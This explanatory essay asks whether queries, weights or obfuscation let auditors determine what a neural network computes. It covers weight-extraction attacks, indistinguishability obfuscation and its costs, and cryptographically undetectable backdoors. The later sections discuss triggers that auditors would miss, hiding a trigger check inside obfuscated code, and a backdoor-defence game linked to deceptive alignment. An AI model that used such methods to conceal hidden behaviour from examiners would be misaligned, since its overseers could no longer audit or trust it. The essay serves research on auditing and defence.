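*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) shows that 2*q* + 1 queries are enough to determine the function of a neural network with *q* parameters, provided the network is made from analytic functions (smooth functions, such as tanh, that a power series describes near every point). Almost any choice of inputs works. Any two settings of the parameters that give the same outputs on those inputs give the same outputs everywhere, much as *n* + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree *n*. A network with 7 billion parameters would need about 14 billion queries.

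This doesn't rule out hidden triggers in practice. Two different analytic functions can't agree throughout any region, however small, so adding a trigger to such a network must change its output almost everywhere. But the change might be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which would matter in the theorem's exact arithmetic and disappear when a computer rounds the output to 16 bits. The theorem also assumes that testers can enter any real numbers, while users of a language model can enter only whole tokens. And it doesn't give an efficient way to find the function from the answers.

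Sarangi and colleagues proved that, even with exact arithmetic, no finite set of test inputs can distinguish all ReLU networks with three hidden neurons. Three neurons can produce a "hat", an output that rises from 0 to a peak and falls back to 0, and a narrow enough hat always fits between two tested points. With enough random queries, any network of the same shape that matches all the answers is probably close to the original on average, but it may still differ by a narrow hat, which adds little to the average difference.

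### What the weights contain besides the function

Many different weight files describe the same function. As with the parity network, the neurons in a hidden layer can be in any order, which gives about 10⁸⁹ orderings for 64 neurons. In a ReLU network, one can also double a neuron's incoming weights and bias (the constant added to its weighted sum) and halve its outgoing weights. The neuron's output doubles, and the halved weights cancel the change.

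Other weights have no effect because they belong to neurons that never fire. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) studied two small image classifiers whose hidden layers mostly had 64 weights each. In each classifier, they found about 100 weights that couldn't affect the output for any input in the range they considered. But a neuron that has stayed off in a million tests may be useless or may fire only on a specific trigger, and its weights could help an examiner decide which.

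Weights can also retain traces of the training data. Such a trace is a fact about the model's function if some prompt makes the model recite the document, and a fact about its form if no prompt does but somebody can work out from the weights that the document was in the training set.

Intermediate values are also part of a model's form, but they can narrow down what function it computes. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. If the auditor can't tell from the activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is good evidence that the answers don't depend on that claim. It isn't conclusive, because the auditor's classifier may miss information that the model's later layers can use. Finding the user's politics in the activations is even weaker evidence that the answers do depend on them,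 since a model might represent the user's politics and never act on them.

The particular weights a network uses to compute a function can also determine how it will behave after somebody changes it. Suppose two networks each have one input and one hidden ReLU neuron. In the first, the incoming and outgoing weights are both 1. In the second, the incoming weight is 10 and the outgoing weight is 0.1. They compute the same function, and both output 1 on the input 1. Somebody then fine-tunes both networks to give a higher output on that input, using one gradient step of size 0.01. This step moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. In the first network both weights become 1.01, and the output rises to about 1.02. In the second the outgoing weight goes from 0.1 to 0.2 while the incoming weight barely changes, so the output rises to about 2.

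An examiner could not have found this difference with any number of queries to the original networks. The order of the neurons, by contrast, does not affect this kind of fine-tuning, so an examiner learns nothing from it about behaviour before or after fine-tuning.

### What the weights make cheap

Knowing how each pixel affects a classifier's output helps in finding an image that it gets wrong. Someone who can only query the classifier can run it on the original image, then once more for each pixel with that pixel slightly changed. For *d* pixels this takes *d* + 1 queries, or 785 for an image with 784 pixels. Someone with the weights can run the network once and then work backwards through its layers, reusing each layer's results for the one before. This backward pass gives the effect of every pixel at once, and the whole calculation takes about as much computation as three ordinary runs.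 Having the weights therefore reduces the computation about 260-fold for this image, and about 50,000-fold for a colour image with 150,000 input values.

The gradient with respect to the inputs is a property of the function, so this advantage is purely computational. It is only a polynomial factor, and it depends on how detailed the outputs are. If a tester sees only the label "cat" or "dog", small changes to a pixel almost never change the label.

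Text is harder to search because nobody can change a token slightly. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about a million ways to replace one token, and a tester would have to try each of them. With the weights, one backward pass gives a rough estimate of the effect of every replacement, so the examiner can run the model on only the most promising ones. The estimates are often wrong, since replacing a token is a large change, but they narrow the search.

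Other operations have no direct equivalent in queries, because a query always runs the original network from input to output. The table compares the computation required for an image classifier with 784 inputs.

| What an examiner wants to know | With the weights | With queries alone |
|---|---|---|
| The output on one image | 1 run | 1 query |
| The effect of every pixel on one output score | work equal to about 3 runs | 785 queries |
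| The activations on one image | 1 run | no direct way |
| The output after deleting a neuron | 1 run of the edited network | no direct way |
| Behaviour after fine-tuning | retrain a copy and run it | no direct way |
| Whether any image produces a given output | no fast method known for all networks | in the worst case, a query for every possible image |

Seeing the activations also makes it much easier to identify a network. Suppose the classifier uses tanh and has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs, for a total of 55,050 parameters. Sarangi and colleagues' general bound is then 110,101 queries if the tester sees only outputs. If the tester also sees all the activations, 785 queries are enough for almost all settings of the weights. The weights are also easy to calculate, because each layer's inputs and outputs give linear equations for them.

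### The argument for giving auditors the weights

Casper and colleagues argue for white-box audits largely on grounds of efficiency. Auditors can test so few inputs that they miss failures they didn't think to look for. Casper and colleagues add that many black-box attacks are inefficient versions of white-box ones. Some use many queries to estimate a gradient that a backward pass would give exactly. Others develop an attack on a model whose weights are public and then try it on the target. This method produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

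These transferred attacks suggest that weights mainly save computation. The attackers never see the target's weights. They use the public model to find promising inputs with little computation, then query the target to check whether those inputs work.

Auditors with the weights can also alter the activations directly and look for changes that cause bad behaviour. This is easier than searching over prompts because activations vary continuously. If no change of a given size causes bad behaviour, then no prompt that would produce such a change should cause it either. But a model that fails this test might still be safe, since there may be no prompt that produces the activations that made it fail.

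An auditor who can fine-tune a model can find out what somebody else could turn it into. For example, developers train models to withhold harmful knowledge, but retraining on a small number of examples can undo this. Querying the original model can't establish what retraining would produce, because the retrained model computes a different function. The auditor's findings matter if the weights are public or might leak, or if the company lets customers fine-tune the model.

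Casper and colleagues also argue that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box. If a model has finitely many prompts, enough queries would cover them all, so the obstacle is again the amount of computation. Having the weights doesn't provide a guarantee either, since verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.

They concede that some black-box methods, such as evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and prompts written by people, are competitive, particularly against language models. But black-box and gradient-guided methods tend to find different failures. Black-box attacks are often readable sentences, while the best gradient-guided ones look like gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to try.

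Google took the opposite position in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act. It argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It also doesn't address access to weights, since the source code that defines and trains a network reveals little about what the network has learned.

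*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) comes closer to a reply. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and argues that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, that the method doesn't depend on how the system works inside, and that it carries fewer risks than deeper access. The first advantage applies only to inputs that auditors actually try, so it doesn't answer the objection that they can try so few. Casper and colleagues suggest addressing the risks of deeper access by letting auditors run white-box tools on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* doesn't claim that queries are always enough, and leaves open when auditors need more.

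### Recovering the weights from queries

Much of this difference disappears if a tester can work out the weights from queries, because the tester can then examine the recovered weights. Liu and colleagues trace the idea to Fefferman, who proved in 1994 that the outputs of a network of sigmoid neurons (a smooth version of threshold gates) determine its architecture and weights, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the neurons.

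The usual method for ReLU networks relies on the fact that the output changes along straight lines, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. Suppose one neuron computes 3*x* − *y*, and the network doubles its output and adds it to those of other neurons. The neuron switches at *x* = *y* = 0, and we assume that no other neuron switches nearby. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Find the bend by querying points along a line and looking for a change of slope.
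2. Move a small distance ε from the bend in both directions along *x*, add the two outputs, and subtract twice the output at the bend. The other neurons cancel out, leaving 6ε. The same test along *y* gives 2ε, so the neuron's weights are in the ratio 3 to 1, ignoring signs.
3. Repeat the test with *x* and *y* increasing together. This gives 4ε, which is 6ε − 2ε, so the weights have opposite signs.
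4. Decide between (3, −1) and (−3, 1) by working out on which side of the bend the neuron is on. This takes further tests.

The tester can't separate the neuron's own weights from the doubling that follows, but doesn't need to, because rescaling leaves the function unchanged. After working out all the neurons in a layer, the tester can calculate their outputs and treat the next layer as if it were the first.

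*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) proves that networks with one hidden layer, and many with two, can be recovered efficiently as long as the weights avoid certain special arrangements. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) proves a similar result for a restricted class of deeper networks whose neurons compute powers instead of ReLUs. But its bound on the number of queries includes the network's width raised to about the square of the number of layers, so the bound is polynomial only if the number of layers is fixed.

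In practice, researchers have recovered larger networks than these. According to Liu and colleagues, Carlini and others recovered a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in 2020, using about 3 million queries and less than an hour. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and others reported recovering a network with 1.2 million parameters and eight hidden layers, but they assumed that everything about the weights except their signs was already known.

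Liu and colleagues ran the full attack on two networks, each with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, using about 300 million and 930 million queries. They recovered more than 99% of the weights that affect the output, but the output still depended on at least one missed weight across about a quarter of the input space. In one network, a single missed weight affected the output on 11% of inputs. With 16 neurons per layer, the attack stalled at the seventh layer because small numerical errors had built up.

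All of these attacks assumed that the tester knows the network's architecture. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed that assumption by guessing the number of neurons in each layer and checking whether the equations behave as expected. They recovered the architecture and all the parameters of a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Their faster method took 44 minutes and about 8.4 million queries, or roughly 150 per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights would take about a trillion queries, but nothing suggests the rate would stay the same for larger models.

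The attacks described so far need precise numerical outputs. A tester who sees only labels can instead look for bends in the boundary between two labels. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) applies this approach to trained image classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The extracted copies gave the same label as the original on more than 98% of random inputs.

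Researchers have mostly recovered only separate parts of transformers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) presents an attack on one kind of block in isolation. It also describes earlier work that used the probabilities returned by a commercial service to reconstruct a language model's final matrix, which turns internal values into scores for tokens. That earlier attack did not determine the matrix's coordinate system.

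### Where recovery fails

A neuron that never switches produces no bend. If it is always off, the tester can ignore it. If it is always on, it passes its weighted sum to the next layer, and the tester must account for it before continuing. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that some neurons in trained networks almost never switch, and that the number of queries needed to observe a switch grows exponentially with depth. They got around this by recovering the combined effect of such a neuron and the next layer. The outputs then don't reveal how the computation is divided between the two layers, which is a fact about the network's form.

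Depth hinders extraction even when the attacker has help. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) let their method use gradients, activations and even the target's parameters in some steps. It still recovered none of the neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest ReLU network. When they used leaky ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of a negative sum instead of 0, it recovered between 51 and 57.

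Better methods might overcome these problems, but no efficient method can recover every network if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* for ReLU networks whose depth stays fixed as their width grows. Even a learner who can query the exact output at any point can't efficiently and closely approximate every such network. The proof only requires that either the learning with errors problem or the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard.

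The proof starts from a shallow network that computes a pseudorandom function on bits. A ReLU network also accepts fractional inputs, which a tester might use to find bends that reveal the weights. Chen and colleagues therefore add layers that turn each input into a bit according to its sign, and another part that pushes the output to 0 if any input is too close to 0 to convert cleanly. Anyone who can query the pseudorandom function can then calculate the network's answer to any query, so fractional inputs reveal no more than bits do. If a tester could learn the network, they could also learn the pseudorandom function, which is assumed to be impossible.

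The theorem doesn't contradict the successful attacks, because it requires only that some networks resist recovery. In Chen and colleagues' networks, a small change to an input usually doesn't change the bit it is converted to, so the bends that the attacks look for reveal the conversion layers but nothing about the key. These networks, like the unobfuscatable threshold networks, are designed by hand. An efficient method already exists for learning networks with one hidden layer from queries.

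### What is left for the code to reveal

Barak and colleagues observed that if testers can efficiently learn a function exactly from queries, its code reveals nothing more about the function. Having the code only saves the computation needed to learn the function, which took less than an hour for Shen and colleagues' digit classifier.

In such cases, queries can reveal much of the network's form. If the copy matches the original apart from the order and scale of its neurons, deleting a neuron has the same effect in both, and the activations differ only in order and scale. Fine-tuning can still give different results, as it did with the one-neuron networks. The tester also has to assume that the original is a ReLU network of the expected kind, since a lookup table could give the same answer to every query.

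The rule applies only to exact learning, which limits its use in searching for hidden misbehaviour. The attacks detect a neuron by finding inputs on which it switches. If a neuron deep in the network switches only on a rare trigger, it will look dead, and the copy will leave it out. Ito and colleagues' method for handling neurons that don't switch reproduces the original's outputs only as long as those neurons stay in the state they appeared to be in. The copy could therefore match the original on every input anyone is likely to try and still lack the trigger, which the original weights would contain.

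## Whether general obfuscation exists and what it would cost for a neural network

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would let a programmer publish code that reveals what a program computes but not how. Nobody has proved that an efficient obfuscator of this kind exists. The best evidence that one does is a 2021 construction that is secure if four well-studied problems are hard, though it is far too slow to run. It followed eight years of proposals, many of which attackers broke.

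### The first candidates

Garg, Gentry, Halevi and three colleagues proposed the first candidate in 2013, using multilinear maps, which extend an older tool called a pairing. Suppose we hide a number *a* by publishing *g*ᵃ, in a group where nobody can feasibly recover *a*. Anyone can add hidden numbers, because *g*ᵃ times *g*ᵇ is *g*ᵃ⁺ᵇ. A pairing also lets anyone multiply two hidden numbers, but only once, because the result is in a different group where the pairing doesn't work. A multilinear map would allow many multiplications in a row, followed by a test of whether the result is zero.

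The 2013 candidate turns a program into a long sequence of matrices. Each step has one matrix for an input bit of 0 and another for 1. The user picks the matrices that match the input, multiplies them and tests the result for zero to get the output. If the map hides the matrix entries well enough, the user learns only the output.

But no multilinear map was known to be secure. The proposed maps hid each number with small random errors, and a successful zero test revealed a number that depended on those errors. Attackers could collect many such numbers and solve for the secrets. Gay and Pass (2021), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Circular Security*, note that the 2013 candidate had no security proof based on a hard problem. Two later constructions had proofs, but attackers showed that the assumptions behind both were false for particular maps.

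Lin then showed that a fixed number of successive multiplications is enough, however large the program. Other researchers reduced the number of factors to two, which an ordinary pairing can handle. Their constructions still needed new assumptions about unusual pseudorandom generators, and few people had tried to break those assumptions.

### From functional encryption to obfuscation

The 2021 construction first builds functional encryption and then turns it into iO. In functional encryption, whoever sets up the system can issue a key for a function *f* that lets its holder learn *f*(*x*) from an encryption of *x*, and nothing else about *x*.

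An obfuscator could encrypt a program *P* together with each possible input and publish all the ciphertexts, along with a key for the function "run *P* on *x*". For 64 input bits, though, there would be 2⁶⁴ ciphertexts. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, credits two papers from 2015 with roughly the same way around this. The idea is to publish a single ciphertext from which users can produce the others as they need them:

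1. The published ciphertext contains *P* and an empty string.
2. A first key decrypts it into two new ciphertexts, one containing *P* and the string 0, the other containing *P* and the string 1. The user keeps the one that matches the first input bit.
3. Another key extends the string by the next bit in the same way, and this continues until the string is the whole input *x*.
4. A final key outputs *P*(*x*).

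A 64-bit input takes 65 decryptions. Each key's function must perform the encryption for the next level. If encrypting took twice as much work as computing the next key's function, the work would double with every input bit. The ciphertexts must therefore be compact, meaning that encryption time grows more slowly than the size of the function.

The security proof goes through the possible inputs one at a time, so it has about 2ⁿ steps for *n* input bits, and an attacker might gain a tiny advantage at each. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, therefore assume subexponential hardness, which means that an efficient attacker's advantage is at most 2^(−λ^ε) for some ε above 0, where λ is the security parameter, which sets the key size. The designer can then choose λ large enough to keep the total advantage over all 2ⁿ steps close to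 zero. With only polynomial hardness, their proof gives functional encryption but not iO.

The remaining step was to build compact functional encryption from a pairing. The construction needs random-looking values to mask intermediate results, and it must compute them from a short encrypted seed by multiplying at most two secret numbers at a time. Ordinary pseudorandom generators are too complicated for that, but Jain, Lin and Sahai found a way to simplify one.

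The construction starts with a generator in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, such as five. The designer publishes the seed in masked form, adding to each bit a combination of secret numbers and an error that is nearly always zero. Anyone can apply the generator to the masked seed, and removing the mask gives the correct value for every output bit whose seed bits have no errors. If one masked bit in 1,000 has an error, about 0.5% of the output bits are affected. The designer knows the errors and compresses the corrections into a short secret list. Expanding the list and removing the mask then require multiplying only two secret numbers at a time.

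### What the construction assumes

The four assumptions are:

- **Learning with errors (LWE).** The results of slightly wrong linear equations in secret numbers look random to any efficient algorithm.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields.** The results still look random if most of the equations are exactly right and a small random share are wrong by an arbitrary amount. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime.
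- **Local pseudorandom generators.** Some pseudorandom generator turns *n* bits into *n*^(1+τ), for some τ above 0, even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
- **Decision linear (DLIN).** In a suitable group with a pairing, someone who sees *g*^*x*, *g*^*y*, *g*^(*xr*) and *g*^(*ys*) can't tell *g*^(*r*+*s*) from a random element.

Cryptographers introduced these assumptions for other purposes, such as public-key encryption, and had tried to break them for years. LPN illustrates why they trust the assumptions. An attacker with 10,000 error-free equations in 10,000 unknowns could find the secret with ordinary algebra. But if 1% of equations are wrong, 10,000 chosen at random are all error-free with probability about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. According to Jain and colleagues, every known attack at this error rate takes on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps or more. The underlying problem,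 decoding random linear codes, dates to the 1950s.

Later versions don't need LWE. *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025) lists the three remaining assumptions as DLIN, LPN over large fields, and either local generators or sparse LPN, in which each equation involves only a few of the secret numbers.

The OpenAI algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 can recover the seed of a local generator in time 2^o(*n*). It applies because each output bit constrains only a few seed bits, which makes recovering the seed a satisfiability problem. This doesn't contradict the assumption about local generators, which only requires attackers to need about 2^(*n*^ε) steps for some ε, and ε could be 1/10. The algorithm also doesn't help attackers in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation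 of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

### Why a quantum computer would break it

DLIN fails if an attacker can compute discrete logarithms, that is, recover *x* from *g*^*x*. Shor's algorithm does this efficiently on a large quantum computer. The attacker would recover *x* and *xr* and divide to get *r*, then recover *y* and *ys* and divide to get *s*. They could then compare *g*^(*r*+*s*) with the element in question to tell whether it is random. All the versions from three or four assumptions use pairings, so they have this weakness too.

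Nobody has a quantum computer large enough to do this. But an obfuscated program is public and doesn't change, so anyone can keep a copy and attack it once the hardware exists. If a programmer wants to hide something for decades, security against today's computers may not be enough.

### Lattice-based candidates

Cryptographers have looked for a replacement in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. LWE is a lattice problem that no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently. Most proposals aim for a weak form of obfuscation called XiO. An XiO obfuscator may run for as long as it would take to write out a function's whole table of outputs, which has about a million entries for a function of 20 input bits, but the program it produces must be somewhat shorter than the table. Gay and Pass explain that XiO is enough to build full iO if LWE is subexponentially hard.

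To build XiO, the obfuscator encrypts the program with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets users compute an encrypted version of the output table without decrypting the program. The obfuscator also publishes a short hint that decrypts the table and, ideally, nothing else. Since the hint depends on secrets, the proof has to assume that LWE stays hard for someone who has seen the hint.

Several assumptions behind lattice-based constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) have failed. Gay and Pass assumed that two encryption schemes remain secure in a certain sense when each encrypts the other's key. They considered this strong evidence that iO exists, partly because all known counterexamples to simpler assumptions of this type were highly artificial. Other researchers later found a counterexample to their assumption. Hsieh and colleagues report a counterexample to a conjecture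 behind a construction by Wee and Wichs, and an attack on a third assumption, called subspace flooding. They also found counterexamples themselves to private-coin evasive LWE, which other researchers had used to obfuscate programs with random-looking outputs. A counterexample is less damaging than an attack, because it may apply only to an implementation chosen to make the assumption fail. Still, by 2025 no lattice-based construction relied on a simple assumption that had survived scrutiny.

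Two papers that year proposed replacements. In several earlier schemes, combining the hint with the encrypted data gave an equation that held only approximately, and the discrepancy leaked information about the errors that protect the secret. Hsieh and colleagues designed hints that look random on their own and satisfy their equation exactly, which removes this leak. *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) also makes its hints as random as correct decryption allows. Both constructions avoid the known attacks, but both need a new assumption, and earlier ones have a poor record.

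*Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) proves that if LWE is subexponentially hard for quantum computers, obfuscating pseudorandom functions under a suitable average-case version of iO is enough to obtain an obfuscator for all circuits. The method replaces homomorphic encryption with a two-party computation in which each party gets a random-looking share of the output and the two shares add up to the real one. This doesn't produce an obfuscator, but designers now have a much narrower class of functions to work on.

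### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published new results on lattice cryptography, which it had shared two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The main result concerns structured lattices. An ordinary LWE instance with 1,024 secret numbers might use a square table of about a million random coefficients. In a structured version, each row is a shifted copy of the row before, with some signs changed, so 1,024 coefficients determine the whole table. This makes encryption much faster but gives attackers a pattern to exploit.

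According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured problems, including some versions of LWE, in quasi-polynomial time. If the number of structured blocks stays fixed, the running time is *n*^O(log *n*), where *n* is the size of each block. For example, *n*^(log₂ *n*) is 2¹⁰⁰ when *n* is 1,024. When *n* is about a million, it is about 2⁴⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ has more than 300,000 digits.

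The algorithm does not threaten deployed encryption. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the US government's lattice standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Those standards keep *n* at 256 and add blocks to increase security, and the number of operations the attack needs rises steeply with the number of blocks. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, nevertheless concluded that the structured problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers in theory. Aaronson later added, in an update quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), that the consequences for encryption might depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce the computation that extra blocks require.

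Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG regards these findings as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure against quantum computers.

For obfuscation, this favours candidates built on unstructured LWE, including Hsieh and colleagues' construction and Branco and colleagues' reduction. Of the constructions discussed here, Cini and colleagues' is most clearly linked to the attack, because part of its proof assumes that a problem called NTRU is hard. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) includes a signature standard based on NTRU among the schemes whose security analysis the results could affect. That doesn't show that the attack works on the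 version of NTRU used for obfuscation. If it did, it would matter more for obfuscation than for deployed encryption, because claims that post-quantum iO exists concern security as keys grow without limit. At large enough key sizes, a quasi-polynomial attack violates any subexponential security requirement.

### What it costs to run

Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has compared the main approaches in a series of posts. The schemes with the most conservative assumptions nest several kinds of encryption inside one another and repeat the process for each input bit. He puts their running time above λ¹⁰, where breaking the scheme takes about 2^λ steps and λ is usually 100 or 120. With λ = 100, λ¹⁰ is 10²⁰ steps, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion steps per second, excluding large constant factors. In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), he says that running one of these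 schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) presents a faster lattice-based scheme that replaces the repeated encryption for each input bit with matrix multiplications. It estimates that this makes the step from functional encryption to obfuscation at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster. That step now takes a negligible share of the total time, and decryption takes nearly all the rest. Buterin calls the remaining computation "planetary" rather than galactic, and still infeasible.

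Diamond iO is faster, but the evidence for its security is weaker. It assumes LWE, a new variant called all-product LWE, and private-coin evasive LWE. Hsieh and colleagues found counterexamples to assumptions of this last type, though they don't necessarily break Diamond iO. Its guarantee for general circuits also depends on an idealised model of pseudorandom functions.

Local mixing obfuscates a circuit through many small random changes, without using lattices or pairings. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, in *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*, compare it to heating a material until its original arrangement disappears. The obfuscator first rewrites the circuit using reversible gates, which can also run backwards. One such gate flips wire *C* unless wire *A* is 0 and wire *B* is 1. Applying it twice changes nothing, so the obfuscator can insert two identical copies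 in a row anywhere in the circuit. It can also swap neighbouring gates that don't affect each other and replace short stretches of the circuit with equivalent ones. The designers hope that nobody can reconstruct the original circuit after enough of these changes.

No proof connects the security of local mixing to a well-studied hard problem. In *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026), Buterin calls the approach a "wild and risky bet" and compares it to the design of hash functions, which took about three decades of proposals and attacks to mature. Supporters of local mixing hope AI can shorten this process to a few years.

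Working demonstrations have been tiny. The roadmap for PSE's *Machina iO*, the project developing Diamond iO, set a target of 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026, and an estimate of the hardware costs would have been enough to meet it. PSE describes the 64-bit target as the first practical iO beyond the scale of a lookup table. The complete table for a function with 20 input bits and a one-bit output takes only 128 kilobytes, so a programmer can publish it. With 64 input bits, the table would take more than two million terabytes.

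### One forward pass

A neural network has far more gates and input bits than the circuits in any of these demonstrations. To process one token, a language model with a billion 16-bit weights multiplies each weight by an activation and adds the result to a running total. Multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers by the school method takes 256 AND gates and about 240 one-bit adders of five gates each, or roughly 1,500 gates. The addition takes another 160 or so. A forward pass for one token therefore needs on the order of 1.6 × 10¹² gates, though other number formats and fixed weights would change these figures somewhat.

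Suppose a conservative scheme takes λ¹⁰ steps per gate, with λ = 100, and a machine performs 10¹⁸ steps per second, roughly the speed of a leading supercomputer. The table shows how long one evaluation would take.

| Program | Gates | Steps when obfuscated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit adder | 8 | 8 × 10²⁰ | 13 minutes |
| Small program | 100,000 | 10²⁵ | 4 months |
| Billion-weight model, one token | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10³² | 5 million years |
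| Billion-weight model, 100-token prompt | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10³⁴ | 500 million years |

These figures are probably far too low because they omit the constant factors behind Buterin's much longer estimate. To produce even one token per day on this machine, an obfuscated model could use at most about 5 × 10¹⁰ steps per gate. That would require the exponent of λ to fall from 10 to between 5 and 6, with no large constants. The number of input bits is also an obstacle, because at about 16 bits per token, the 64-bit target covers a prompt of only four tokens.

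The size of the obfuscated program might be less of a problem. Jain and colleagues point out that their assumptions also allow obfuscation of programs with loops, where the size of the result depends on the program's length, not its running time. A network could then reuse the same multiplication routine instead of having a separate circuit for each weight. This would shrink the file but wouldn't remove the computation needed to run it.

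Local mixing writes out every gate. In Buterin's example, each ordinary gate becomes two reversible ones and gets its own wire. The billion-weight model would therefore need 3.2 trillion reversible gates. Recording which three wires each one touches would take about 50 terabytes before any mixing, compared with 2 gigabytes for the original weights.

The amount of computation that obfuscation requires may fall quickly. Buterin compares obfuscation to SNARKs, short proofs that a computation was done correctly, which were similarly impractical around 2010. He hopes a series of improvements will eventually cut the running time to a day on a powerful graphics processor, at least for some useful programs. A billion-weight model would need much larger improvements than a small program.

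Someone who only wanted to hide a trigger could obfuscate just the part that checks for it. If that part had 100,000 gates, it would be 16 million times smaller than the circuit for one token. But the guarantee would cover only that part. An examiner would see an ordinary network with a block of obfuscated code attached, which would be a reason for suspicion.

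## Whether hidden behaviour in a network can be detected or removed

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a program misbehave on certain inputs, called triggers. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks can contain triggers that no efficient inspector can find, in restricted cases even with access to the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) pursues similar guarantees for deep networks. An examiner may therefore be unable to tell in advance whether a network contains a trigger. But a trigger has no effect until somebody enters it, so a defender can still check each input as it arrives, or correct the network's outputs without knowing whether they are wrong.

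### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse the checking of inputs as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game concerns a class of functions that turn *n* bits into a 0 or a 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. It has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a function *f* from the class and a probability distribution over its inputs.
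2. A random draw from this distribution determines the trigger *t*.
3. The attacker, who now knows *t*, chooses an altered function *g* from the same class. The outputs of *f* and *g* must differ on *t*, but they may differ on a random input with probability at most ε.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives *f* with a new random input or *g* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

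The defender receives only one of the two functions, with white-box access to it, and can draw random inputs from the distribution. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the altered one, so guessing wins half the time. A class of functions is defendable if a single method wins with high probability against every attacker.

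If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would in general be impossible. The attacker could pick two functions that differ on only a few inputs, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose the class consists of all functions that output 1 on exactly one input, and all inputs are equally likely. If the attacker learned the trigger *t* before choosing *f*, it could choose an *f* that outputs 1 only on *t* and a *g* that outputs 1 only on another random input. Whether given *f* or *g*, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 at a random point and 0 on the input provided. In the actual game, the attacker must choose *f* before the trigger is drawn at random. *f* almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger, so *g* must output 1 there to differ from *f*, and the defender can reject whenever the output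 is 1.

### Relearning the function from samples

If the defender has unlimited time, the result depends almost entirely on ε and on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input has VC dimension 1, because its functions can give any single input either label but none of them outputs 1 on two inputs. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues developed the game.

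Christiano and colleagues proved that if the attacker may alter a fraction ε of inputs, the defender's best chance of winning for a class with VC dimension *d* is at least 1 − 15*d*ε and at most 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2, or 50% if that is higher. If *d* is 1,000 and the attacker may alter one input in a million, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. If the attacker may alter one input in 1,000, no defender wins more than 50.05% of the time. For a network with 7 billion weights and a similar VC dimension, the 98.5% guarantee would require the attacker to alter at most about one input in 7 trillion.

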